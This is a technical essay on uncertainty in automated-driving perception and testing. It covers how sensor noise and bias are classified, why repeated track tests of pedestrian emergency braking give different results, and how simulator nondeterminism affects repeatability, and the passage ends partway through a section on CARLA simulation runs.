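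Taken to its limit, this argument leaves nothing aleatoric. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) acknowledges that, with complete knowledge and unlimited resources, even uncertainty usually regarded as aleatoric might become epistemic. That would include the cloud cover and the pedestrian's next step, which Burton and colleagues class as aleatoric. If the weather counts as aleatoric because the tester cannot predict it, so should the grain in a dark image. The machine-learning side also overreaches when it classes all measurement errors as aleatoric, since a lidar that reads 30 centimetres too far every time has a systematic error.

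### What averaging removes

Suppose someone uses one lidar to measure the same distance x over and over. Reading number i is

rᵢ = x + b + eᵢ

where b is a bias, the same in every reading, and eᵢ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the noise in each reading is independent of the rest, the average of n readings is x + b + ē, and the variance of ē is σ²/n. Averaging therefore divides the noise variance by n and leaves the bias as it was.

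Let the bias be 0.30 metres and the noise 0.20 metres. The typical total error is then √(b² + σ²/n).

| Readings averaged | Noise left (m) | Bias left (m) | Typical total error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an engineer took 100 readings from the lidar that averaged 30.30 metres and considered only their scatter, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the dummy was between 30.26 and 30.34 metres away. The true distance of 30.00 metres is far outside that range, and more readings would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

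Sensor noise is aleatoric and sensor bias is epistemic, but the usual test for aleatoric uncertainty, that more data doesn't reduce it, seems to classify them the other way round. More readings reduce the noise in the average but not the bias. The confusion comes from the word "data". Kendall and Gal are concerned with the error in the next observation, and earlier observations don't reduce its noise. The bias is epistemic because a different kind of data would reveal it, even though more readings of the same kind would not.

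The engineer estimates the bias by taking 100 lidar readings of a target at a surveyed distance, then subtracts the average discrepancy from later measurements. Noise in the readings leaves the correction uncertain by 0.02 metres. If the surveyed distance may also be wrong by 0.05 metres, that error carries over into the correction. A later average of 100 readings then has a typical error of about 0.06 metres instead of 0.30. Czarnecki and Salay, drawing on the GUM, likewise caution that a correction can reduce an identified systematic error but leaves doubt about whether the correction is adequate.

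Averaging also works less well when errors persist from one reading to the next. If every pair of readings has a correlation ρ, the variance of the averaged noise is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With ρ = 0.5, 100 readings reduce the noise only from 0.20 metres to 0.14, and a million readings would do hardly any better. A moving car rarely has time to take even 100. At ten readings a second, that takes ten seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres.

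### A bias the car can measure for itself

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper's example of epistemic uncertainty is the diameter of the car's own wheels, which the car needs to know precisely to measure its speed reliably. The uncertainty is large just after the car starts, and measurements reduce it during the drive.

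Suppose the software assumes a tyre diameter of 0.65 metres, but the worn tyres measure 0.64. Every speed reading is 1.6% too high, or about 0.9 km/h at 60 km/h. Counting more wheel turns doesn't help, because each turn adds the same proportional error. But over a kilometre the wheel count gives 1,016 metres, and satellite positioning accurate to a few metres would reveal the 16-metre error. The software has to keep updating its estimate of the diameter, because tyres wear down over time and expand when they warm up.

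Werling and colleagues are less definite about perception, writing that some of its uncertainties "can also be interpreted as being of an aleatoric nature". They find the distinction hard to draw in some situations but "not crucial", because probability theory can be used to propagate both kinds of uncertainty into an estimate of risk.

That is true only if the calculation accounts for which errors repeat. Suppose an engineer compares single lidar readings with surveyed distances, finds a typical error of 0.36 metres and treats all of it as independent noise. The engineer would then claim an error of 0.036 metres for an average of 100 readings, about an eighth of the real error. Werling and colleagues guard against this by modelling the influences that several uncertainties share. The problem also arises between sensors. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant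 Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows that testing a redundant set of sensors is feasible when their errors are only weakly dependent.

A network can mistake bias for noise in the same way. In Kendall and Gal's method, the network outputs an estimate f and a variance σ² for each input, and training minimises

(y − f)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the true value. The first term penalises errors less when the network predicts a large variance, and the second stops it from predicting a large variance everywhere. Nobody has to label the uncertainty, because the variance that minimises this loss is the average squared error for inputs of that kind.

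Suppose the training data come from many cars. Each car's lidar has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 metres, plus a fixed bias. The biases average zero across the cars, with a standard deviation of 0.30 metres. If nothing in the data identifies the car, the best estimate of the error variance is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 square metres, and the method counts all of it as aleatoric. That is a fair description of the fleet, but about 70% of the variance comes from fixed errors that each car's owner could remove by calibration.

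### Camera, lidar and radar errors by mechanism

Real errors seldom stay as constant as b or vary as freely as eᵢ. The table sets out how some common ones behave.

| Error | From one reading to the next | From one vehicle to another | With the conditions | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photon and thermal noise | Varies at random | Similar for the same sensor model | Worse in low light and in heat | Longer exposure, larger lens, cooling, averaging |
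| Miscalibration | Stays the same | Differs | Drifts with temperature, vibration and knocks | Calibration against a known target |
| Dirt | Stays until someone removes it | Differs | Builds up in spray and mud | Cleaning, detecting blocked areas |
| Glare | Lasts as long as the angle to the light | Similar for the same design | Depends on the sun and on headlights | Lens hood, wider brightness range, another type of sensor |
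| Multipath reflection | Lasts while the geometry stays the same | Similar for the same design | Depends on walls, barriers and wet surfaces | Cross-checks with other sensors, finer angular resolution |
| Limited resolution | Repeats for the same scene and position | Same for the same sensor model | Worse at long range | Finer sensor, moving closer |
| Occlusion | Lasts while something blocks the view | Same from the same position | Depends on the layout of the scene | Another viewpoint |

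Photon noise is the clearest example of aleatoric sensor error. If a pixel collects 100 photons on average, the count varies by about 10 from frame to frame, or 10%. At 10,000 photons the variation is 1%. Heat adds more noise by releasing electrons in the image chip at random. Engineers know the statistics of both effects well but can't predict the noise in the next frame. They can halve the relative variation in the photon count by making the exposure four times as long, but this blurs anyone who is walking.

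The amount of noise also depends on conditions. Kendall and Gal distinguish noise that is constant for all inputs from noise that varies with the input. Their network predicted more aleatoric uncertainty at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) lists heavy rain, fog, snow and low light as conditions that add noise. Uncertainty about how much noise to expect in fog is epistemic, because engineers can measure it, but the noise in any one foggy image is still random.

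Miscalibration comes closest to a fixed bias, but a fixed error in angle produces a position error that grows with distance. A camera turned half a degree to one side misplaces a pedestrian by 9 centimetres at 10 metres and by 44 centimetres at 50 metres. A calibration that only checks nearby targets can easily miss the error. Khan and colleagues also mention delays. If a reading is a tenth of a second old, a car approaching at 50 km/h is already 1.4 metres closer to the pedestrian than the reading indicates. Software can correct a constant delay, but a delay that varies unpredictably acts like noise.

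Glare is seldom random, though it often looks that way. The date, the time and the car's heading determine where the sun appears in the image, so a tester who logs all three can predict much of the glare. Multipath reflection, in which a radar signal bounces off a barrier or a wet road and produces an echo that appears to come from the wrong place, also depends on geometry. The same scene would produce the same false echo, but a small change in the car's position can move or remove it.

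Rain shows how much the variation in sensor error can depend on what engineers choose to record. Raindrops absorb and scatter a radar beam, and the effect of each drop depends strongly on its size, so the same rainfall rate can weaken the beam by very different amounts. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) draws on about two years of measurements at a test site in Cardington, UK. The two organisations also calculated the loss for a 77-gigahertz car radar from drop sizes recorded across the UK, and found a very wide spread at any given rainfall rate.

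Since they calculated every loss from the drop sizes, differences in drop size account for all of that spread. But an engineer whose ODD lists only the rainfall rate has to treat the spread as chance. Listing only the rate may still be sensible, because the car has to be able to check every condition in its ODD while driving, and few cars could carry an instrument for measuring raindrops. The site matters too. None of the Cardington points lay above the standard curve for loss against rainfall, and the team's working hypothesis is that Cardington never gets the rain that forms over mountains, which more years of data from there would not capture.

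Even a detailed weather record leaves some variation unexplained. On 20 October 2022, the same team pointed lidar at three identical targets at 16, 53 and 69 metres through a downpour, moderate rain and then fog. The weather was practically the same at all three targets, but the strength of their reflections changed very differently over time. The team reports that the same weather can strengthen the reflection from one target, weaken that from another and leave a third unchanged. It attributes a drop at about 17:00 to condensation, probably on the lidar, the targets or both. Reflection strength also depended strongly on very small details of the viewing geometry. Nobody yet knows how much of the remaining variation is random and how much has a cause that the instruments did not record.

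### A faulty signal or a faulty interpretation?

If water condenses on the target, the lidar may be correctly measuring a weaker reflection. Strictly speaking, the sensor error is then zero, but the car still has less information to use. Czarnecki and Salay's perception triangle helps to locate such problems. It connects the real situation, the sensory data and a concept, such as "pedestrian", which they define as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider.

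Perception gets from the situation to the concept in two steps. First, the sensory channel, the whole path of information from the object to the sensors, produces data such as images and radar returns. Algorithms then interpret the data, for example as a pedestrian standing still. Rain and condensation interfere with the first step, but the second can fail even when the signal is perfect. Feng and colleagues mention motorised tricycles, which are common in Asian cities and very rare in Western Europe. A network trained only on European streets might misclassify one in a sharp, well-lit image, and the remedy would be more varied training data rather than a better camera.

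It isn't always obvious whether the sensor or the software failed. Kendall and Gal cite the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. If the camera recorded slightly different brightness values for the two, the software misread a usable signal. If both were so bright that every pixel reached its maximum value, the difference was lost before the image reached the software.

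Engineers can investigate by replaying the recording. Werling and colleagues store the sensor data and true positions from their track tests so that they can run each new software version on the same input. If a better network detects the trailer in the old recording, the signal was good enough and the earlier network caused the error. If it doesn't, the cause is still unknown, because an even better network might detect the trailer.

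Czarnecki and Salay identify seven factors that influence perceptual uncertainty. The first two are how clearly the developers have defined the concept and how well the development data cover the situations in the ODD. The third is how much the situation hides what the car needs to know, through distance, darkness, clutter or occlusion. The fourth is sensor properties, such as range, resolution, noise and calibration. The fifth is labelling errors, the sixth is uncertainty about what the model has learned, and the seventh is the possibility that operation differs from training. The factors affect one another. For instance, a vague definition of "pedestrian" makes it harder to choose development scenarios, and gaps in those scenarios add to the uncertainty about the model.

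Czarnecki and Salay don't divide the factors into aleatoric and epistemic, and sensor error would be hard to confine to one of these categories. Calibration comes under sensor properties, but a camera that is misaligned in service, when the training cameras were aligned, comes under the difference between operation and training. Such a difference can matter more than the size of the error. Suppose every lidar in the training fleet reads 0.30 metres too far, and the labels give the true distances. The network will learn to subtract 0.30 metres. If the supplier then removes the bias, the network will place every pedestrian 0.30 metres too close.

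### How far the two classifications agree

Treating noise and bias separately resolves much of the conflict. For a given sensor in given conditions, the noise in the next reading is aleatoric. The bias is epistemic, and so is the noise level if nobody has measured it. Werling and colleagues make a similar division when they analyse three sensors that may each miss a pedestrian. They treat each miss as a chance event and the probability of a miss as something the engineers don't fully know. Burton and colleagues' classification suits the bias and the unknown miss probability, while Kendall and Gal's suits the noise.

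The division also exposes a weakness in Burton and colleagues' explanation of poor repeatability. A constant bias is the most clearly epistemic part of sensor error, but it affects every run the same way, so the results would be consistent but wrong. Sensor error can make results differ only if it varies between runs, either as noise or as a bias that changes when, for example, someone remounts the lidar or the lens gets dirty.

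Errors that depend on the conditions are harder to classify, because they move from one class to the other as engineers discover their causes. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated tests of how far away a sensor detects a car that partly blocks the lane. A team first changes one factor at a time, in 100 runs, and finds no significant effect from turning the blocking car by 30 degrees. It then tests every combination of four factors, in only 96 runs, and finds a clear effect. In the equation that generated the data, the angle has no effect at 8 metres a second, the speed at which the team first tested it, but at 17 metres a second it shortens the detection distance by eight times the standard deviation of the noise. If nobody recorded the angle, the sensor would look far noisier in fast runs than it is.

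In another of their illustrative examples, the blocking car's offset and angle and the automated car's speed explain about 48% of the variance in the logarithm of the detection distance. The remaining 52% goes into the risk simulation as noise. Some of it may be chance, and some may have unrecorded causes. Patterns in the unexplained variation can help distinguish the two. Werling and colleagues note that a camera's position and velocity errors can remain correlated after known factors are accounted for, because the camera calculates velocity from successive positions and the known factors don't explain everything. Independent noise would show no such correlation, but the absence of correlation wouldn't prove that every cause had been found.

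Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty from limited sensor resolution is aleatoric or epistemic, even when they understand the mechanism. If neighbouring lidar beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a pedestrian half a metre wide reflects only one or two beams in each row, compared with five or six at 25 metres. Feng and colleagues call the uncertainty from such sparse returns aleatoric. The 2026 study of city traffic calls the uncertainty from sparse traffic sensors epistemic, because several patterns of traffic could fit the same few readings. The two groups seem to differ in what they hold fixed. A detector that must judge a single scan cannot recover the missing points, but a car that drives on will collect them within seconds.

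Occlusion is the hardest case to classify. *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written directions, lists occlusion among the causes of irreducible, aleatoric uncertainty. But it classes uncertainty about the shape and identity of objects as epistemic, because more views could reduce it. A developer who calls the uncertainty about the child behind the parked van epistemic has to show that the car slows down in time to get a second view.

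## Why does repeating a physical test give different results?

Sensor noise gives a car slightly different data in every run of a track test, and the surroundings, the car and the test equipment change between runs too. Measurement scientists define repeatability as how well results agree when the same people repeat a procedure on the same object, with the same equipment, in the same place and within a short time. They define reproducibility as how well results agree when some of these conditions change, for example when a second laboratory tests the same car with its own dummy. But Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) treat the two terms as synonyms in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*.

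*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) gives the result of every run in a series of track tests. AAA, the American motoring association, drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace, with five valid runs in each condition. By day, a Honda Accord avoided the dummy every time, and the smallest gap in each run was 2.94, 2.62, 2.41, 2.66 and 2.80 metres. The standard deviation of these gaps, the usual measure of repeatability, is 0.20 metres. Weng and colleagues mention another measure, the range that should contain 95% of repeated results. Here it is very roughly 2.3 to 3.1 metres.

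This scatter did not change the outcome. But at night, the same car avoided the dummy twice, hit it once at 17.5 km/h, and hit it twice at full speed without any warning. AAA described the test the same way for all five runs.

### What the test description leaves open

A concrete scenario gives every listed parameter a fixed value. No driver or robot can match those values exactly, so testers set tolerances. AAA accepted a run if the car stayed within 1.6 km/h of its intended speed and 0.3 metres of the lane's centre, and the dummy stayed within 0.4 km/h of its intended speed and 0.1 metres of its intended path.

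Even within these tolerances, two valid runs can give opposite results. Suppose a car starts to brake at 1 g, about the most that a dry road allows, when the dummy is 5.8 metres ahead. From 38.4 km/h it just stops in time, but from 41.6 km/h it hits the dummy at 16 km/h. *Simulations on Consumer Tests* (2015) explores such tolerances by varying the approach speed in a European braking test.

The driver's reactions also affected AAA's results. The driver held the accelerator steady until the car gave a warning, then had half a second to release it. At 40 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in that time.

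Some conditions have no stated value. AAA ran its day tests in full daylight, with clear visibility and no rain, but the sun could be behind the dummy in one run and behind the car in another. A protocol can list more conditions, though no list covers everything. For example, the *Testing Protocol* (2024) from ANCAP, the Australasian crash-test programme, has sections on the track, the weather, the surroundings and the preparation of the car. Song, Engström and Runeson reviewed the literature and interviewed engineers for *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021). They found it unclear how to define a scenario that includes every relevant object and factor, and they reported that failures are hard to record and replicate.

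Clothing shows how much an unspecified condition can change a test result. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs at night for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, using a dummy in four outfits under three levels of street lighting. When the dummy wore black, the Mazda cut its speed by 30% on an unlit road and by 84% under the brightest lighting. When they added reflective strips to the black clothes, the Mazda didn't slow down at any light level. The Honda never slowed down for the strips or for a reflective jacket, while the Subaru avoided a collision in all but one of its 53 runs. If a protocol specified only an adult dummy at night, all of these combinations of clothing and lighting would count as the same test.

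### How a fixed scenario becomes a random draw

Weng and colleagues describe a test with the equation

s(t+1) = f( s(t), u(t); ω(t) )

Here s is the observable state of the test, such as positions and speeds, and u is what the tester controls. The last term, ω, covers disturbances such as wind and road friction, and any randomness in the robot's own software. A tester who repeats a run uses the same starting state and the same u, but ω takes new values.

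A tester might run the same braking test twice on a sunny afternoon, with a dummy in the car's path. Between the runs, the sun sinks by a couple of degrees, and the dummy's coat reflects less light towards the camera. The camera also adds new noise to every pixel. The detector gives each image a score, and the car brakes only if the score reaches a threshold. The tyres have warmed up since the first run, which changes how quickly the car stops. If the tester records neither the sun's height nor the tyres' temperature, each outcome looks random to them.

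The computer can also make results differ between runs. *Vehicle and UAV Detection and Tracking with LTE Downlink Reference Signals* (2026) describes an emulated experiment on detecting vehicles with mobile-phone signals, in which results varied about as much between runs on identical inputs as between runs with different noise.

Small changes matter most when the average score is near the detection threshold. Suppose the car brakes if the score is at least 0.50, and noise gives the score a standard deviation of 0.04. If the average score is 0.70, the detector practically never misses the dummy. Even if a lower sun reduces the average by 0.04, it misses only about 3 times in 100,000. But if the average is 0.52, the detector misses 31% of the time, and the same reduction raises that to 69%.

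The outcome also varied between AAA's daytime runs with a Tesla Model 3. With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the car gave a warning in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed at only 0.2 g, through the electric motor, after the driver released the accelerator. It missed the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs and hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. At 0.2 g a car needs more than 30 metres to stop from 40 km/h, and the earliest warning came at 27 metres, so in the three misses the dummy must have walked clear before the car reached it. The warnings came at 25.5 metres or more in the three misses and at about 23.8 metres in the two collisions. A delay of as little as 0.15 seconds therefore separated a near miss from a collision. AAA doesn't explain why some warnings came later.

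### How much do track results vary?

The table shows how many of the five runs in each condition of AAA's tests ended without a collision. The high-visibility outfit was a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, of the kind road workers wear.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
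| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The Malibu's night runs with ordinary clothes varied the most. The car avoided the dummy once, with 1.23 metres to spare, and hit it at 11, 21, 35 and 39 km/h in the other four runs. The Accord gave the same result in all five night runs with high-visibility clothing, hitting the dummy at full speed each time.

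The results of some braking tests vary much less. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, tested a Jeep Grand Cherokee once a month for four months under draft procedures from 2014, with another vehicle as the target. Speed reduction differed by less than 1.6 km/h from month to month, though some of the differences were statistically significant, and the Jeep met the criterion in at least seven of eight trials in every condition. A vehicle straight ahead probably leaves a braking system more margin than a pedestrian crossing in the dark.

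### Variation within and between scenarios

A failure in a test suite can come from a scenario that always fails or from bad luck in one that usually passes. Let q be the probability that a run of a given scenario fails, with the unlisted conditions varying as they normally do, and let p be the average of q over the scenarios. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the variance of a single outcome is

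p(1 − p) = mean of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The first term on the right is the variation within scenarios, which remains when someone repeats a scenario. The second is the variation between scenarios.

Two suites of 100 scenarios can both fail 10% of runs in different ways. In the first, every scenario fails one run in ten. In the second, one scenario in ten always fails and the others always pass. The total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both, but all of it lies within scenarios in the first suite and between scenarios in the second.

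If a tester runs each scenario once and counts ten failures, either explanation could be right. A count of seven or thirteen wouldn't show which is right, because the tester doesn't know in advance how many scenarios always fail. Running each scenario a second time would distinguish the two explanations. The table gives the expected number of scenarios with each pair of results.

| Result of two runs | Every scenario fails one run in ten | One scenario in ten always fails |
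|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 81 | 90 |
| One passes and one fails | 18 | 0 |
| Both fail | 1 | 10 |

Half the share of scenarios with mixed results estimates the variance within scenarios. For the first suite, this is 0.18 / 2 = 0.09. A tester with little time can rerun only the ten scenarios that failed. In the first suite about one of them will fail again, and in the second all ten will.

The same calculation works for AAA's results if each combination of car, lighting and clothing counts as a scenario. AAA recorded 18 collisions in 80 runs over 16 scenarios. After a correction for the small number of runs in each scenario, roughly half of the variance lies within scenarios, so even someone who knew the car, the lighting and the clothing would often have been unable to predict the outcome.

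If ten scenarios always fail, engineers can replay them, look for the triggering condition and perhaps exclude it from the ODD. If every scenario fails occasionally, they have to look for something that all the scenarios share, such as a detection threshold with too little margin. The cause may also be an unlisted condition. Suppose these occasional failures all happen when the sun is less than ten degrees above the horizon, as it is in one run out of ten. Splitting every scenario into a low-sun and a high-sun version would then move all of the variance from within scenarios to between them.

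Repeats have a price when the aim is to estimate the overall failure rate. With k scenarios drawn at random from a large collection and m runs of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

(variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios / m) / k

A tester with 100 runs can run 100 scenarios once each, which estimates the failure rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, whether the variation is all within scenarios or all between them. Running ten scenarios ten times each also gives 3 points in the first case, but 9.5 points in the second. Repeats are therefore better for learning why runs fail, but new scenarios usually give a more precise estimate of the failure rate.

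### How many clean runs are enough?

Five clean runs of one scenario are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance of n passes in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five runs. That chance first falls below 5% at 29 runs, so a tester needs 29 clean runs to reject a failure rate of 10% at 95% confidence. Rejecting a rate of 1% takes 299. The Camry had 20 clean runs, which AAA spread over four conditions. A car that hit the dummy one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of 20 clean runs.

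The 29 runs also have to be independent, and they have to include the conditions in which the detector might fail.

A small number of runs also makes verdicts hard to reproduce. Suppose a protocol passes a car only if it avoids the dummy in all five runs. A car that fails one run in ten will pass 59% of the time, so two laboratories will reach opposite verdicts on it 48% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

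Regulators have had to decide how to treat failed runs. The carmakers' association OICA supported a statistical approach to failed tests of automatic braking, but a UN working party postponed the decision, according to records on the regulations website GlobalAutoRegs. An amendment on the number of test runs and the analysis of failures took effect in January 2021, according to *UN R152* on the same website.

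### A repeatable estimate from random runs

Two laboratories may be able to agree on a failure rate even though they can't make individual runs agree, but averaging alone is not enough. Capito and colleagues repeated a published simulated driving test 100 times on the same driving software. Each repeat stopped once its estimate seemed precise enough, yet the 100 repeats gave 100 different estimates of the risk and used very different numbers of simulated drives.

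Disagreements like these can reverse a safety ranking. Capito and colleagues also used the conventional procedure to test two controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, 35 times each. They compared every result for one controller with every result for the other. In 35 of the 1,225 pairs, the controller that was riskier according to their own method appeared safer.

Their solution is to round the estimate to a grid that all the laboratories share. The laboratories divide the range of possible results into intervals of width α, and each reports the midpoint of the interval that contains its estimate. If one interval is 8% to 12%, laboratories that estimate 9.6% and 10.3% both report 10%, even though their individual runs still differ.

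Rounding to a grid with intervals of width α adds an error of up to α/2, and two estimates still differ after rounding if a grid edge falls between them. If the organiser places the grid at random, this happens with probability D/α, where D is the distance between the estimates and is less than α. For 90% agreement, the intervals therefore have to be about ten times as wide as the average distance between two estimates. Capito and colleagues suggest that the organiser draw the grid's position at random and give it to the laboratories as a secret code.

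Weng and colleagues extended the method to more kinds of test. The user chooses an accuracy γ, the probability c that an estimate misses the true value by more than γ, and the acceptable probability β that two laboratories disagree. A formula then gives α. The user must be able to bound the measured quantity. Testers who deliberately oversample dangerous situations must also bound the weights that correct for this. The runs must be independent, and the laboratories must use the same grid and the same target distribution of test cases. The earlier method also requires an upper limit on the risk of any robot in the programme.

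Weng and colleagues tried the method on a real humanoid robot, measuring how precisely it returned its hand to a reference point. They set γ to 0.1 millimetres, c to 5% and β to 10%, which made the intervals 0.19 millimetres wide. Of 200 repetitions, 196 gave the same result as the first test. Each repetition took about 600 movements, whereas the industrial standard for robot arms recommends 20 to 50 samples per reference point. In simulated driving tests, 95 of 100 pairs of results agreed.

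These results are better than the mathematics guarantees. If two laboratories' estimates are spread evenly over the permitted range of plus or minus 0.1 millimetres, a randomly placed grid with intervals of 0.19 millimetres separates them about 35% of the time, but the theorem's upper limit is 10%. The limit is wrong because the proof overstates the value of an integral. The experiments presumably did well because the estimates lay much closer together than γ required. The paper also claims that any fixed grid will work, but if a grid edge lies at the true value, about half of all pairs of estimates will disagree.

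Pass-or-fail tests on a track would need far more runs than testers usually make. Weng and colleagues' stopping rule requires about 2,450 runs to estimate a car's 10% failure rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Rounding can add nearly 2 more percentage points of error.

The earlier method also needs many samples. Capito and colleagues used 145,800 to test a simulated pendulum, with a permitted error of 0.1 in the failure probability and a guaranteed agreement of only 60% between repeats. For the two-legged robot, they allowed an error of 0.2 and used 10,939 samples. All the repeats agreed in both cases, but the intervals for the two-legged robot were 0.29 wide, so a controller that fell over in 5% of tests could have received the same score as one that fell over in 25%.

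The shared distribution is probably the hardest assumption to meet outdoors. A laboratory in northern Sweden and one in California can use the same dummy and grid, but they cannot draw light and weather from the same distribution. Their estimates may then converge on different failure rates, and more runs will only make the difference clearer.

### Should testers remove the variation?

The variation may be worth keeping, because a car will meet different clothes, light and road surfaces in service. If AAA had used only ordinary clothes, it would have found that the Accord avoided the dummy in two of five night runs, but not that the car missed the dummy every time in the clothing that road workers wear. Kidd and Spivey warn that a standard dummy may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for it, and they recommend that testing organisations consider varying its clothes. Weng and colleagues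 point out that a procedure is perfectly repeatable but useless if it returns the same number whatever the robot does.

A comparison between cars is unfair if one of them faces the sun. *The Development of a Consumer Test Procedure for Pedestrian Sensitive AEB* describes how an early European consumer test for pedestrian braking was therefore developed using physical trials to find the conditions required for repeatability and reproducibility. Some of the variation comes from the way the test is run. When a driver is slow to release the accelerator or the dummy's platform strays 10 centimetres off its path, the result reflects those errors more than the detector's performance.

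It makes sense to reduce the variation that comes from the test equipment, and to choose and record the conditions that will vary in service, as Kidd and Spivey did with clothing and lighting. To save time, they stopped testing a condition when two runs in a row showed almost no braking or almost complete braking, and made at most three runs in any condition. This puts more runs where the results are mixed, but it easily misses occasional failures, since a car that fails one run in ten will pass two in a row 81% of the time.

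Unrecorded variation is much less useful. A tester who leaves the weather to chance and makes five runs in one evening has sampled only that evening's weather, and can't tell which condition caused a failure. If AAA hadn't recorded the warning distances, the Model 3's daytime result would be just two collisions in five runs. The distances show that both collisions happened in the runs where the warning came latest, so an engineer can design the next runs to find out what delays the warning.

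## Does simulation make tests repeatable?

An engineer who wants to know what delays a braking warning can rebuild the scene in a simulator and keep the sun's position, the dummy's path and the tyre temperature the same in every run. Several widely used driving simulators still give different results from run to run, although a program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs should compute exactly the same result.

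### What a fixed seed should guarantee

A driving simulator works in short steps, often a twentieth of a second long. In each step, it calculates the car's sensor readings, sends them to the driving software, receives steering and braking commands, and moves every road user accordingly. Any randomness comes from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a list of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always produces the same list. Unlike a test track, a simulator computes disturbances such as wind and sensor noise from the seed, so it should be able to repeat them.

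Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin call this variation intentional in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Developers add it to make the simulation realistic. For example, a simulated lidar may occasionally drop weak reflections, and simulated drivers may choose their manoeuvres with probabilities taken from real traffic. Variation is unintentional if it comes from a bug or from a component that doesn't run the same way twice, and no seed controls it.

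A fixed seed makes a simulation run repeatable, but every rerun then uses the same random values. Suppose simulated sensor noise makes a car fail to detect a pedestrian in one run out of 50. If an engineer reruns one seed a thousand times, the car will fail either every time or never. With a thousand different seeds, it would fail about 20 times. An engineer tracing a fault should therefore keep the same seed, while one estimating a failure rate should use a new seed for each run and record it.

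Two versions of the driving software may get different noise even with the same random seed. If the new version draws one more random number than the old one, every later number is used for a different purpose, and the engineer may mistake the effect of different noise for the effect of the new code. Giving each sensor and each road user its own list of random numbers avoids this.

### How the same program produces different results

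Many driving simulators use a game engine, the software that calculates motion and draws images in video games. CARLA, an open-source simulator popular with researchers, runs on the Unreal Engine. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews why such engines seldom repeat a run exactly. Game developers optimise for speed because players want smooth, fast images and don't mind if the same move has a slightly different outcome.

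An engine can gain smoothness by varying the time step, using the time it took to draw the last image as the length of the next step. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres a second brakes at 10 metres per second squared, so it should stop in exactly 5 metres. A simple program moves the car at its current speed for one step and then lowers the speed. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the simulated car stops after 5.25 metres, and with steps of 0.1 seconds, after 5.50 metres. If the step length depends on how busy the computer is, the car can hit a dummy in one run of a test and stop short of it in another.

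A second program running on the computer can also change the order of the calculations. The simulator's work runs in threads on several processor cores at once, and the operating system doesn't always schedule them in the same order. The order affects even simple sums, because computers round after every operation. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Graphics processors do many such sums in parallel, so the last digits of their results can differ between runs.

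Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that rounding errors contribute to the variation. Chance and colleagues object that rounding alone can't cause any, since a computer that performs the same operations in the same order will make the same rounding errors. They argue that results vary because the order of operations changes, which changes the rounding errors. They also mention rarer causes, such as memory errors from background radiation and path-finding programs that break ties between equally good routes in an uncontrolled way.

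Delays in messages between programs also cause variation between tests. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs for the camera, the neural network and the motors send each other messages. If a camera image arrives late, the driving software receives an outdated view of the scene. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists message delays and fluctuations in the neural network's running time among the reasons why a simulated rover behaves differently in identical tests.

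### Paths that differed by up to 59 centimetres

Chance and colleagues measured how much repeated runs varied in CARLA 0.9.6 at a simulated T-junction. They wrote six short tests in which cars and pedestrians either collided or passed each other, and ran each test 1,000 times. Every car and pedestrian followed preset points 10 centimetres apart, so the tests involved no automated driving software. They fixed the time step at 0.05 seconds and made the simulator wait for each step to finish. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the runs at every tenth of a second, and reported the largest value in each test.

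They considered up to 1 centimetre acceptable, since a tester has to tell a collision from a near miss.

| Test | Largest deviation, all runs (cm) | Before any collision and at 75% load or less (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 | 0.7 |
| Two cars collide | 31 | 0.98 |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 | 0.05 |
| Car hits the pedestrian | 59 | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

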